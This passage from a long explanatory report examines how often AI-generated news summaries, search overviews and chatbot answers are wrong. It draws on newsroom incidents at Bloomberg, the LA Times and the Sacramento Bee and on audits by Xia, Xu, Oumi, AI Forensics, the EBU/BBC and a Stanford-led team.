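A Post spokesperson defended the podcast as a beta, a public test version, and said products get a full launch only if they succeed with customers. That is a fair answer to complaints about mispronounced names but a weaker one to invented quotations, which misrepresent a real person even in a test. The Post's own testers had also already found that most scripts weren't fit to publish, so it is hard to see what more it needed to learn from the public. In mid-December, the Post said it would keep publishing the podcasts, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*.

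The Los Angeles Times had a different kind of failure in March 2025. Its Insights tool went beyond the text of opinion pieces by rating their political leaning and adding other views on the topic. One of those pieces was a column by Gustavo Arellano about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, near Los Angeles. According to the AI note on the column, quoted in TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, local accounts occasionally describe the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" rather than "an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat".

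The last few words could be read as a criticism of those accounts, but most people who saw the note took it as sympathy for the Klan. New York Times reporter Ryan Mac drew attention to it, and some readers canceled their subscriptions, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The Los Angeles Times removed the tool from that column a day after launching it. The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day* notes that the paper did not withdraw Insights entirely. Checking the note against its sources might well have turned up no errors, since some local accounts may really describe the Klan that way, but an editor who read it beneath Arellano's column would probably have seen the problem at once.

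### Bloomberg's three dozen corrections

On January 15, 2025, Bloomberg began putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of news stories on its terminal, the data service that traders use (Roush, 2025, *Bloomberg starts AI-generated news summaries*). By the end of March, it had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries, according to a New York Times report excerpted in *Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries* (Price, 2025). In one case, the article correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans.

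The underlying articles seem to have been right, so the summaries were not faithful to them. Such errors could also cost a reader money. Bloomberg promotes the summaries partly as a way for financial professionals to save time, and a trader in a hurry may act on a tariff's date without reading further.

Bloomberg removed the faulty summaries and added notes to the affected stories. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 such removals with a Google search. Disclosing errors is better practice than replacing them silently, as X did with a false report of Jimmy Carter's death. But it also makes Bloomberg look worse than a publisher that quietly deletes its errors, because outsiders can count only the corrections a newsroom discloses.

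It isn't clear whether an editor had read the summaries that went wrong. Siegler's *An AI Solution in Search of a Problem, Creates a Problem* quotes a statement from the Times report in which Bloomberg said its journalists can block a summary before a story is published or remove it later. That doesn't mean they have to read each one. Subject experts at the company also evaluate summaries to improve the model, which would help later summaries more than those already published.

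Bloomberg said that 99% of its AI summaries currently met its editorial standards and that it publishes thousands of articles a day. It did not say how many of those articles had summaries, so outsiders cannot calculate a correction rate. If 1% of summaries were substandard throughout the roughly 73 days between the launch and the Times report, the 36 known corrections would account for all the substandard ones only if Bloomberg had published about 3,600 summaries, or roughly 50 a day. At 1,000 a day, about 730 summaries would have been substandard, some twenty times the number known to have been corrected.

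Several explanations are consistent with the 99% figure, and they have very different implications for review. Bloomberg may have summarized only a small share of its articles, or journalists may have removed most of the bad summaries before readers saw them. Some of the bad summaries may have broken a style rule without being false. Many errors may also have stayed up because nobody noticed them.

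Siegler, a technology writer, didn't see why a publisher would show summaries so prominently if even 1% of them fail, and asked Bloomberg to make them smaller and optional. Bloomberg told its critics that the summaries complement its journalism, not replace it. It has since extended them and added a tool that summarizes news about each company, according to WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg expands GenAI summary options on Terminal*.

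### Reviewed summaries in Norway

Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Bergen, has reported more about checking AI summaries than most publishers. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The paper doesn't let AI write those stories, but AI summarizes each finished one. The reporter checks the summary, and then an editor does. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked the paper's development editor, Jan Stian Vold, how this was going.

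Vold guessed that about one summary in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the AI has missed what the reporter considers the main point. The AI almost never invents anything. The paper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. At 15 to 20 stories a day, that rate would mean 550 to 730 fixes a year.

The reporter's check takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, by Vold's estimate, and the editor's takes another minute or two. Writing a short version by hand takes three to five minutes. The AI summary therefore saves a lot of time when the checks are quick, but when each takes two minutes, the total is about the same as writing by hand. An editor would presumably look at a handwritten version too, which would add to its time.

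Trattner says checking takes little effort because the checker reported the story and already knows the right answer. Anyone else would have to read the story first, and perhaps look things up. This seems right, and it implies that a central desk checking summaries for a whole newspaper would be slower or less thorough than the reporters.

All of these figures are one editor's estimates. Trattner directs a research center partly funded by Bergens Tidende and its owner, Schibsted Media, and discloses this. The main problem is that the two error figures measure different things. The one-in-ten figure covers every kind of fix, including grammar, while the zero covers only critical mistakes that somebody noticed. If the unedited drafts contained almost no critical mistakes, the newspaper would have a clean record even if its reporters had barely checked them.

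Schibsted also automates some of the checking. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, an AI model suggests headlines, search terms and other details for about 200 new articles a day, and a second model reviews the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Some of those rejections may have been false alarms, and the figure covers more than summaries, but it is higher than Vold's one in ten. Johanna Johansson of Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Condensing a finished article for the person who wrote it may be one of the easiest tasks for a model.

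Journalists at NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, can use an OpenAI model to generate bullet-point summaries, which they must review line by line. The summary appears beneath the main picture, mostly hidden until the reader opens it, with a note that AI wrote it and NRK's journalists reviewed it. Across 89 articles over eight days in May 2024, readers who opened the summary spent a median of 49 seconds on the page, compared with 25 seconds for those who didn't, according to Reuters Institute's *How Norway’s public broadcaster uses AI-generated summaries to reach younger audiences*.

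NRK's developers take this as a sign that the summary draws people into the article. It may, but people who open a summary are probably already more interested in the story, and reading the bullet points takes time. The report's figure for how many people opened a summary is also doubtful, because it gives 359,000 clicks on 1.2 million page views as 19%, when those numbers give 30%. VG similarly found engagement about 20% higher among readers who opened its summaries, according to WAN-IFRA, a global association of news publishers. These results are encouraging for newsrooms that worry about summaries replacing their articles, but they don't show whether the summaries are accurate, because a reader could just as easily spend 49 seconds with an inaccurate one.

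### Errors that reviewers missed

An error got through at the Sacramento Bee despite a checking rule much like the one in Bergen. The Bee's owner, the newspaper chain McClatchy, uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to turn reporters' stories into versions for different audiences. McClatchy tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In April 2026 the Bee published one such version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman who has since resigned. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reporters on the original story had reviewed the new version, as McClatchy requires, and missed the error.

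After someone noticed, the paper removed the line but published no correction, which CJR describes as an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. The company disputes that there was a factual error. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said the journalists had confirmed that the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a certain statement. Even by his account, the reviewed text left readers unsure who had made the statement, which mattered a great deal in this story.

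This casts some doubt on the idea that the original reporter is the best checker. Reporters who know a story well should quickly spot a missing main point, but they may be worse at spotting a small mix-up because they can read the correct version into a faulty sentence. The Bee's reporters also had a harder job than those in Bergen, since an alternate version of a whole article contains many more claims to check than a few bullet points.

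A smaller example is Bulletin, a service from the British newspaper The Independent. Google's Gemini rewrites the paper's stories as five to ten bullet points, which appear under the original reporter's name, and the same editor handles both versions. In April 2025 the paper's UK editor, Chloe Hubbard, said a journalist checks each one to make sure the AI hasn't done something wrong, "which it doesn't do, which is interesting". *Independent says readers ‘often prefer’ stories on new AI ‘Bulletin’* (Maher, 2025) includes her remark next to a screenshot of a Bulletin story. The story's first bullet point begins "Former President Trump is poised to escalate the US trade war", although Trump had been back in office for more than two months.

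The model had probably learned the phrase from four years of articles in which it was correct, much as ChatGPT kept naming Francis as pope. The editor may have missed it for the same reason. Few readers would have been misled about who was president, but the same check could also miss an outdated title for someone less famous. The Independent had commercial reasons to be pleased with Bulletin, which had drawn a million article views in one day that week.

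Hubbard's confidence points to a difficulty that will probably grow as models improve, which is that reviewers may read less closely when they rarely find errors. A reporter who checks two summaries a day will find an error about once a week if one summary in ten has one, and so has good reason to keep reading closely. If one in a thousand does, an error turns up about once every two working years, and by then the reporter may only be glancing at the summaries. Better models should still reduce the number of published errors, but review is likely to catch a smaller share of the errors that models still make, and those may be the hardest to see.

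Few publishers give both the number of corrections and the number of items. Business Insider comes closest. According to Tani, by December 2025 it had published fewer than a dozen AI-written stories under human editors, and one had a minor correction. If there were eleven stories, the long-run correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 40%. The Daily Beast also tried AI with safeguards, for the 150-word news summaries it calls "cheats", and an error still got through, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

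AI summaries can also enter a newspaper through a reporter's notes. In 2026 The New York Times attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, that was an AI tool's summary of his views presented as a quotation. In its correction, which CJR reprints, the Times said the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. The error predated the article, so an editor would not have caught it by comparing a later summary with the article.

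A fairer test of review would count the same kinds of error in each summary before and after a journalist checked it. VG already has much of the material. According to WAN-IFRA, it compares the published text with the AI's draft to train its models further. Separating factual corrections from style edits would show how many factual errors its journalists catch. Finding the errors they miss would take a second reader who didn't know which summaries had already been checked.

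## Audits that compare summaries with their sources

Publishers themselves reported most of the newsroom error rates above, and few of those rates come with the number of summaries checked. Outside researchers have since collected thousands of summaries from browsers and search pages and compared each one with its source. These audits mainly measure faithfulness or, for search answers, grounding. Different audits count sentences, smaller claims or whole answers, and the same summaries can look good or bad depending on the unit.

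### Browser summaries

Xia and colleagues used 15,000 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, center and right. In February and March 2026, their software opened each article in Chrome, Edge and Comet and prompted each browser's own assistant to summarize it. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, for a total of 41,331 summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then graded each summary sentence by sentence.

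In the average summary, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% could not be verified from the article alone. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, at 88.3%, followed by Comet at 83.4% and Chrome at 76.6%. The outlet's politics made almost no difference.

Counting every contradictory or unverifiable sentence as an error would overstate the error rate. A human annotator checked 880 sentences from 90 of the summaries and flagged 163, of which 19 contradicted the article and 144 were unverifiable. Of the unverifiable sentences, 19 added accurate background and another 19 used information from elsewhere on the web page, such as the title of a video. One of the contradictory sentences corrected the article, which had mistaken a chapter title for the title of Anthony Fauci's book.

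The most common real fault was wrong attribution, which accounted for 51 of the 163 flagged sentences. In one article, a single rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would start sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials expected only that there would be sweeps in several cities. The summary attributed the whole prediction to both. The annotator found outright inventions in only nine sentences, about one in every hundred summary sentences, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained an invention. One said that Donald Trump had declined to name the target cities "due to security concerns", though the article gave no reason.

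Some pages displayed a CAPTCHA, a test that asks visitors to prove they are human, instead of the article, and Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. The researchers discarded more than 600 Chrome responses for this reason, compared with seven each from Edge and Comet, so the 82.8% figure does not include them. Chrome may have based these summaries on the headline in the page's address or on information the model already had about the story. Discarding them makes sense in a study of how browsers condense articles, but it probably makes Chrome look more reliable than it is.

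The articles were also about eight months to two years old when the browsers summarized them. By then the models could have learned about many of the events from other sources, so the results may not hold for newly published stories.

### From sentences to whole summaries

Even if 82.8% of sentences are supported, most summaries can still contain at least one unsupported sentence. If each sentence independently had an 82.8% chance of being supported, a five-sentence summary would be fully supported about 39% of the time (0.828⁵). A ten-sentence summary, which is close to the average length in the hand-checked sample, would be fully supported about 15% of the time.

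But sentences probably don't fail independently. Some articles are harder to summarize than others, and a model that misunderstands who is suing whom is likely to repeat the mistake. When errors cluster in this way, more summaries have none. Suppose half of all five-sentence summaries were perfect and each sentence in the other half had a 65.6% chance of being supported. The overall rate would still be 82.8%, but 56% of the summaries would be fully supported.

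Xia and colleagues found that the actual shares of fully supported summaries were 42.1% in Comet, 25.3% in Edge and 12.1% in Chrome. The average, 26.5%, is well above 15%, which suggests that unsupported sentences are somewhat bunched in the same summaries, although differences in length could account for part of the gap. Length may also explain why Comet had a higher share of fully supported summaries than Edge but a lower share of supported sentences.

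The same data therefore show that articles support about five sentences in six and that nearly three summaries in four contain at least one unsupported sentence. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC also counted whole answers when they found that 45% of AI assistants' answers to news questions had a significant problem. So comparing that figure with the 17% of browser sentences that lacked support makes the browsers look better than they are.

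### Slant and tone

A summary can also change a story's ideological slant even when every sentence is accurate. Xia and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The summary had less slant than the article for 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones, while about 95% of neutral articles got neutral summaries.

Some of this shift could be noise, since GPT-5.2's slant ratings matched a human rater's only 80% of the time. If it wrongly rates a neutral article as biased but rates the summary correctly, the summary appears to have removed a bias that the article never had. But noise alone should leave the share of neutral texts about the same. That share rose from 61% of the articles to 75% of Edge's summaries, 68% of Chrome's and 63% of Comet's, so the effect is clear in Edge but slight in Comet.

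Edge moderated 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41% versus 23% on average). After reading a sample, the researchers suggested that this is partly innocent, because praise often lies in an article's framing, which a summary easily loses, while criticism tends to be its substance. This difference between praise and criticism doesn't explain why Edge stands out. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise" summary, but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

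Summaries reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in only 2% of the others. They reduced fear in 21% of fearful articles and introduced it in 12% of the rest. In summaries that were more fearful than their sources, the researchers mostly found missing context and weaker hedging. One article reported that a fire was under control and then described how it started. The summaries gave the same facts but began with the outbreak, which made them more alarming.

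### AI Overviews and their citations

An AI Overview usually summarizes several sources chosen by Google, while a browser summary has only one. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches from a location in Virginia between March 13 and April 21, 2026. About half concerned sports. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches (7,583).

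The rate for politics was 7.5%, so Google seems to limit AI Overviews on political topics without excluding them. This fits an earlier study of more than 17,000 Australian search results by the research center ADM+S, which found AI Overviews on some political and news searches between April and June 2025.

Xu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. A claim is often smaller than a sentence. For example, a list of channels showing the NFL draft became one claim per channel. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims, or about one in nine:

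- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims. One overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available from the seller AXS, which none of its sources named.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. Another overview had the Artemis II spacecraft orbiting the Moon, when its sources described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about the remaining 1.4%.

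The true share of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5%. Fewer than half of the claims about climate and weather passed, largely because forecasts had changed by the time the software fetched the cited pages. About 95% of claims about health and 94% of claims about politics passed.

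Errors were concentrated in some overviews here too. The overviews had about 13 claims each, and 89% of claims were supported. If errors occurred independently, roughly 22% of overviews would be fully supported, but 41.9% were.

Nearly 30% of the sites cited in Google's AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, although Google describes the overviews as backed by top web results. The cited sites were more credible on average, scoring 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings, compared with 0.61 for the first page. One reason is that social media and video sites supplied half of the first-page links. The top three results, however, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. Many people don't scroll much further than the top three, so they may gain little from Google's selection.

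Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of a summary's sources was largely unrelated to how well those sources supported its claims. Even if Google gives the model better pages, the model can still add details that none of them mentions, such as a ticket seller.

### Oumi's test for The New York Times

Oumi, a startup that makes tools for building AI models, tested the accuracy and grounding of Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 Google searches in each of two rounds, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions with an answer key. The overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports these figures.

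According to the article, the share of correct answers that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Those numbers appear to come from a much smaller comparison. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives the same percentages for 158 questions on which Oumi could reliably collect the overview and its citations in both rounds. They are also shares of all 158 answers, including the wrong ones. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but questions selected this way may not be typical of the other 4,000.

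In Oumi's Gemini 3 round, only 39% of the 1,609 answers with usable citations were both correct and fully supported, and the links supported 67% of individual claims. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of claims were supported for the same product a few weeks later. Much of the gap probably comes from what each grader could read. Oumi's grader had the highlighted passage from each linked page, along with the page's title and address, whereas Xu's had the full page. A claim confirmed only further down the page would fail Oumi's test but pass Xu's. Oumi's test is closer to what readers see when they follow a link and glance at the highlighted lines.

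Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. On the first point, Webb replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three percentage points of their scores on a smaller, corrected version that Google prefers. That difference is about a third of the 9% that Oumi counted as wrong.

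The second objection, that the test questions are harder than a typical day's searches, is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that each question is in SimpleQA because at least one AI model failed it. Oumi also did not test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

However, news poses difficulties that a set of settled facts does not capture. The Star describes a Toronto man who saw a story about Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when the wrestler had died. The AI Overview said there were "no credible reports" of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it.

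### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year come to about 571 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that overviews are wrong as often in everyday use as they were on SimpleQA.

The first assumption is false. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, assumes that half of searches produce an AI Overview and calculates 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% of searches produce one, which would reduce the estimate to about 7 million an hour. The last column below gives the estimates if everyday searches had a third of SimpleQA's error rate, a fraction chosen only for illustration.

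| Searches that show an AI Overview | Errors an hour if 9% are wrong | Errors an hour if 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% | 26 million | 9 million |
| 13.7% | 7 million | 2 million |

Even 13.7% may be far off for Google as a whole, because it comes from trending searches in one country. Most of those were a few words long, and searches phrased as questions produced an overview 65% of the time. The error estimate could also be too low, because Oumi graded only the answer to the question. An overview with the right date and a wrong name in its next sentence counted as correct. Millions of errors an hour is plausible, but tens of millions would require overviews to be common across all searches and nearly as error-prone as they were on a deliberately difficult test.

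### How the wording of a search changes the answer

Oumi's questions were also neutrally worded, but people often search in words that suggest the answer they expect. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam used a week of Google results from January 2026 to compare neutral searches, such as "15-minute cities", with ones that reflected a conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation". A 15-minute city is an urban planning model that conspiracy theorists believe is a plot to monitor and control residents. The researchers also searched for chemtrails, the idea that aircraft trails are part of a secret program to alter the weather.

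The conspiratorial wording produced notably different overviews. Most still rejected the theory, but often by calling it misinformation without giving reasons. Of the overviews on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. One answer about 15-minute cities, smart cities and "control" described critics as worried about "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance".

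Google replied that its overviews aim to match web content to the words in a search. That helps explain the problem but is a weaker excuse for it, because a search for a phrase used by conspiracy theorists will tend to match pages they wrote. One overview linked to a book on Amazon by a prominent conspiracy theorist. An audit that checks overviews against their cited sources could miss this problem entirely, and it would have passed the Google overview that advised people to eat rocks.

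Google's overviews handled chemtrails better, rarely mentioning the theory. Google had demoted some chemtrail results in response to criticism from researchers in 2015. Newer theories have not had a decade of such attention. The study covers only two topics, so the 12.5% is not a general rate for conspiracy theories.

### Stereotypes in Apple's phone model

Notification summaries are harder to collect than search answers because they appear on private phones. Instead of collecting them, the nonprofit AI Forensics built an app that fed invented texts to Apple's on-device model. AppleInsider explains that the app was built with the tools that let outside developers use the model.

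One test used 200 generated news stories that were identical except for the main character's ethnicity. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time when the person was White, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. AI Forensics concluded that the model treats White people as the default. Every sentence in those summaries could be faithful to its source, so an audit like the browser study would find nothing wrong. Detecting the bias requires comparing what many summaries leave out.

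A second test, described in AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), used 70,000 ambiguous workplace scenes, such as one that mentions a doctor and a nurse, then uses a pronoun that could refer to either. In 77% of cases, the summary assigned the pronoun to one of them. Of those choices, 67% followed gender stereotypes, whereas random guesses would do so about half the time. Choosing either person was the more basic fault, because the model could have kept the ambiguity.

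AI Forensics also tested 900 ambiguous scenes involving other social traits, such as religion or disability. Apple's model invented a connection in 15% of them, compared with 6% for Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third the size. The Decoder reports that 72% of the connections Apple's model invented matched stereotypes, as did 59% of Gemma's. Together, these figures imply that Apple's model invented a stereotyped connection in about 11% of the scenes and Gemma in about 3.5%.

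AppleInsider mainly objects that real messages may not contain such ambiguous pronouns. AI Forensics acknowledges that it designed the texts to probe for bias and that real notifications may be worded differently. A friend who texts "she's running late" has usually made clear who "she" is. The tests therefore show how the model interprets ambiguous pronouns, but not how often real messages contain them. This objection applies less to the ethnicity result, because those stories stated the ethnicity outright. However, 200 generated stories are a small sample. Apple's notification feature also uses an adapter trained for summaries, so it may behave differently from the model that developers can use.

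### How far to trust an AI grader

The browser and search audits all used language models as graders, because paying people to check 98,020 claims would be very expensive. Critics of Oumi's study asked how one AI could validly judge another when both make mistakes. Whether the grading is valid depends largely on how carefully the researchers compared the grader's judgments with people's.

Xia and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's grades with human labels on 880 sentences and found 94% agreement. That is good, though a grader that approved every sentence would have scored about 81%, because most sentences were fine. Two annotators who separately labeled 269 of the sentences agreed on 87% of them before settling their differences.

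A bigger difficulty is that competent graders differ in strictness. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three models check the same 11,943 claims, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had made while citing YouTube videos. Depending on the subject, GPT-5.2 found 12% to 19% of the claims unsupported, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast found about 4% to 6%. Most of GPT-5.2's objections were that a claim overstated what the video said. If a video says a diet may help and the summary says it helps, a strict grader will object and a lenient one may not. News summaries often drop such qualifiers, so the choice of grader can change an audit's headline figure by a factor of two or three.

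Grok 4.1 Fast, which graded the AI Overviews, was the weakest of the three models when compared with human annotators. Measured against one annotator's labels, it missed 14 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged six supported ones. Xu and colleagues gave it different instructions and got better results, with people agreeing on 98 of 100 verdicts. The two mistakes were again too generous. However, the sample had only 20 verdicts for each label, too few to rule out a modest number of misses. If one in 20 of the claims it approved were unsupported, the rate of unsupported claims would rise from 11% to about 15%.

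Oumi published less about its checks. It graded support with its own unreleased model, and the one check Webb describes in any detail covered 25 overviews. The finding that Gemini 3's answers had less support than Gemini 2's is somewhat more reliable than the percentages, because a consistently strict grader would be strict with both models.

Human graders can miss false sentences when they judge a whole summary at once. By the usual definition, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right. They had five language models check individual sentences in four collections of summaries that people had already labeled. All five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful, depending on the collection. A reviewer checked 78 of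 the flagged sentences against the sources and found 61 unfaithful.

The evidence suggests that people asked for one verdict per summary will miss errors they would catch if they had to judge each sentence. It was clear in two of the collections and mixed in the others, and none of them covered a current news product.

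## Audits that test answers to news questions

The browser and AI Overviews audits began with a summary and checked it against its source. Other studies put news questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini and judge the answers. These tests catch more kinds of failure because the assistant has to find its own sources before summarizing them. Their published failure rates are hard to reconcile. In the first half of 2026, two groups tested chatbots on American elections, and one found factual errors in 0% of answers while the other judged 90% of answers flawed.

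### The broadcasters' study of 2025

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized one of the largest such tests. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) explains the method in unusual detail.

The organizers started with questions that audiences had searched for and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organizers did not choose questions to be difficult or to trick the assistants. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to all four assistants and asked them to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites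 but lifted those blocks for the test.

Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorializing (adding a judgment that the source did not make). A factual mistake was significant only if it could materially mislead a reader. The sourcing rule was stricter, and an answer with no link to a specific page automatically had a significant issue.

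By these rules, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The overall figure rises to 81% if minor issues are included.

Some of the factual errors concerned the law. Perplexity described surrogacy as illegal in the Czech Republic, where the law neither forbids nor permits it. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's evaluator called the mistake "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

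Excluding sourcing problems, the assistants did worst on whether Trump was starting a trade war (48% of answers had a significant issue) and how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake (47%). They did best on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup (9%). Several answers about the earthquake repeated an early American estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE noted that the estimate came from a forecasting model, which had given that range a probability of 35%. Leaving out the probability makes a rough forecast look like a death toll.

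Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of Copilot (37%), ChatGPT (36%) or Perplexity (30%). Almost all of the difference came from sourcing. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it credited a broadcaster with a phrase such as "according to Radio France" while linking to another site or to nothing. The EBU suspects that Gemini did this because the test questions asked it to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. If so, people who don't ask for that would see the problem less often.

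Gemini did best on factual accuracy. The study's raw counts show significant inaccuracies, not including misquotations, in 14% of its answers and in 16% to 20% of the other assistants' answers. Without Gemini, the overall rate of significant issues would fall from 45% to about 34%. The 45% is therefore a fair summary of how often answers fell short of the broadcasters' standards, but it is not the share of answers that were false.

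### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024 and published it the following February. The EBU report compares the BBC's results from the two rounds to see whether the assistants had improved. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a drop to put down to chance. Failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance with samples of this size.

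The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement. On the other hand, the second round's organizers had to choose the questions further in advance, which excluded stories that were still changing fast.

In another early test, in March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked each to identify the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. The test measured how well they could trace a text to its publisher, which is a different skill from answering a question about the news. The products have also changed a great deal since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

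The EBU (2025) said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue its research on a rolling basis. Time is an obstacle, because checking a single answer could take a journalist several hours. The published results describe assistants from mid-2025, when free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash.

### Questions about the same day's news

A Stanford-led team used AI to write and score its questions, which let it test much newer stories. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected articles from six regional BBC services every day from February 9 to 22, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers. One question was about the date on which the Turkish district of Keçiören had separated from its neighbor. The wrong options were plausible and close to the right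 answer, so a general idea of the story would not be enough.

Six chatbots with web search answered every question, usually within a day of the article's publication. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, followed by Grok 4 (95.0%), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7%), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4%), GPT-5 (85.0%) and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model (69.0%). Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, but the researchers estimated any advantage from this at about one percentage point. These results are a big advance on those from around 2022, when the best systems scored about 60% on a comparable English-language test.

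The answer options helped a lot, however. On one day in April the researchers asked the questions both with and without them, and average accuracy was 87% with the options and about 70% without. A model that could answer 84% of the questions unaided and picked one of five options at random for the rest would score about 87%, so lucky guesses explain only about three of the roughly 16 points lost. The options probably also help a model identify what kind of detail to look for and rule out answers that don't fit. Even with web search turned off, the models got 51% to 61% of the English questions right. People who ask about the news don't normally supply five possible answers, so 70% is the better guide to the accuracy they would get.

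All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other five languages. They could read Hindi well enough, but they often made mistakes because they found an English page on the same subject with a different figure. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while the English sources gave 10% to 12%. For Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since BBC Hindi carries more of the local stories that are difficult for models everywhere, and the researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States.

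Failing to find a relevant page, or finding one with different details, accounted for 71.5% of the errors. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3%, and dropping or misapplying a qualifier for 1.5%. Unfaithful wording was a large part of the problem in the browser audit, but there the browsers started with the right article. A question with one short answer also gives a model fewer chances to get a qualifier wrong than a ten-sentence summary does.

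### Questions with a false premise

People often misremember the news and ask about something that didn't quite happen. Suzgun and colleagues tested how models handle such questions, using 100 in English that each contained a small falsehood. One was based on a BBC report that described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked for the makeup of the group of six survivors, and one of the options was the description of the dead. Models could also choose a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

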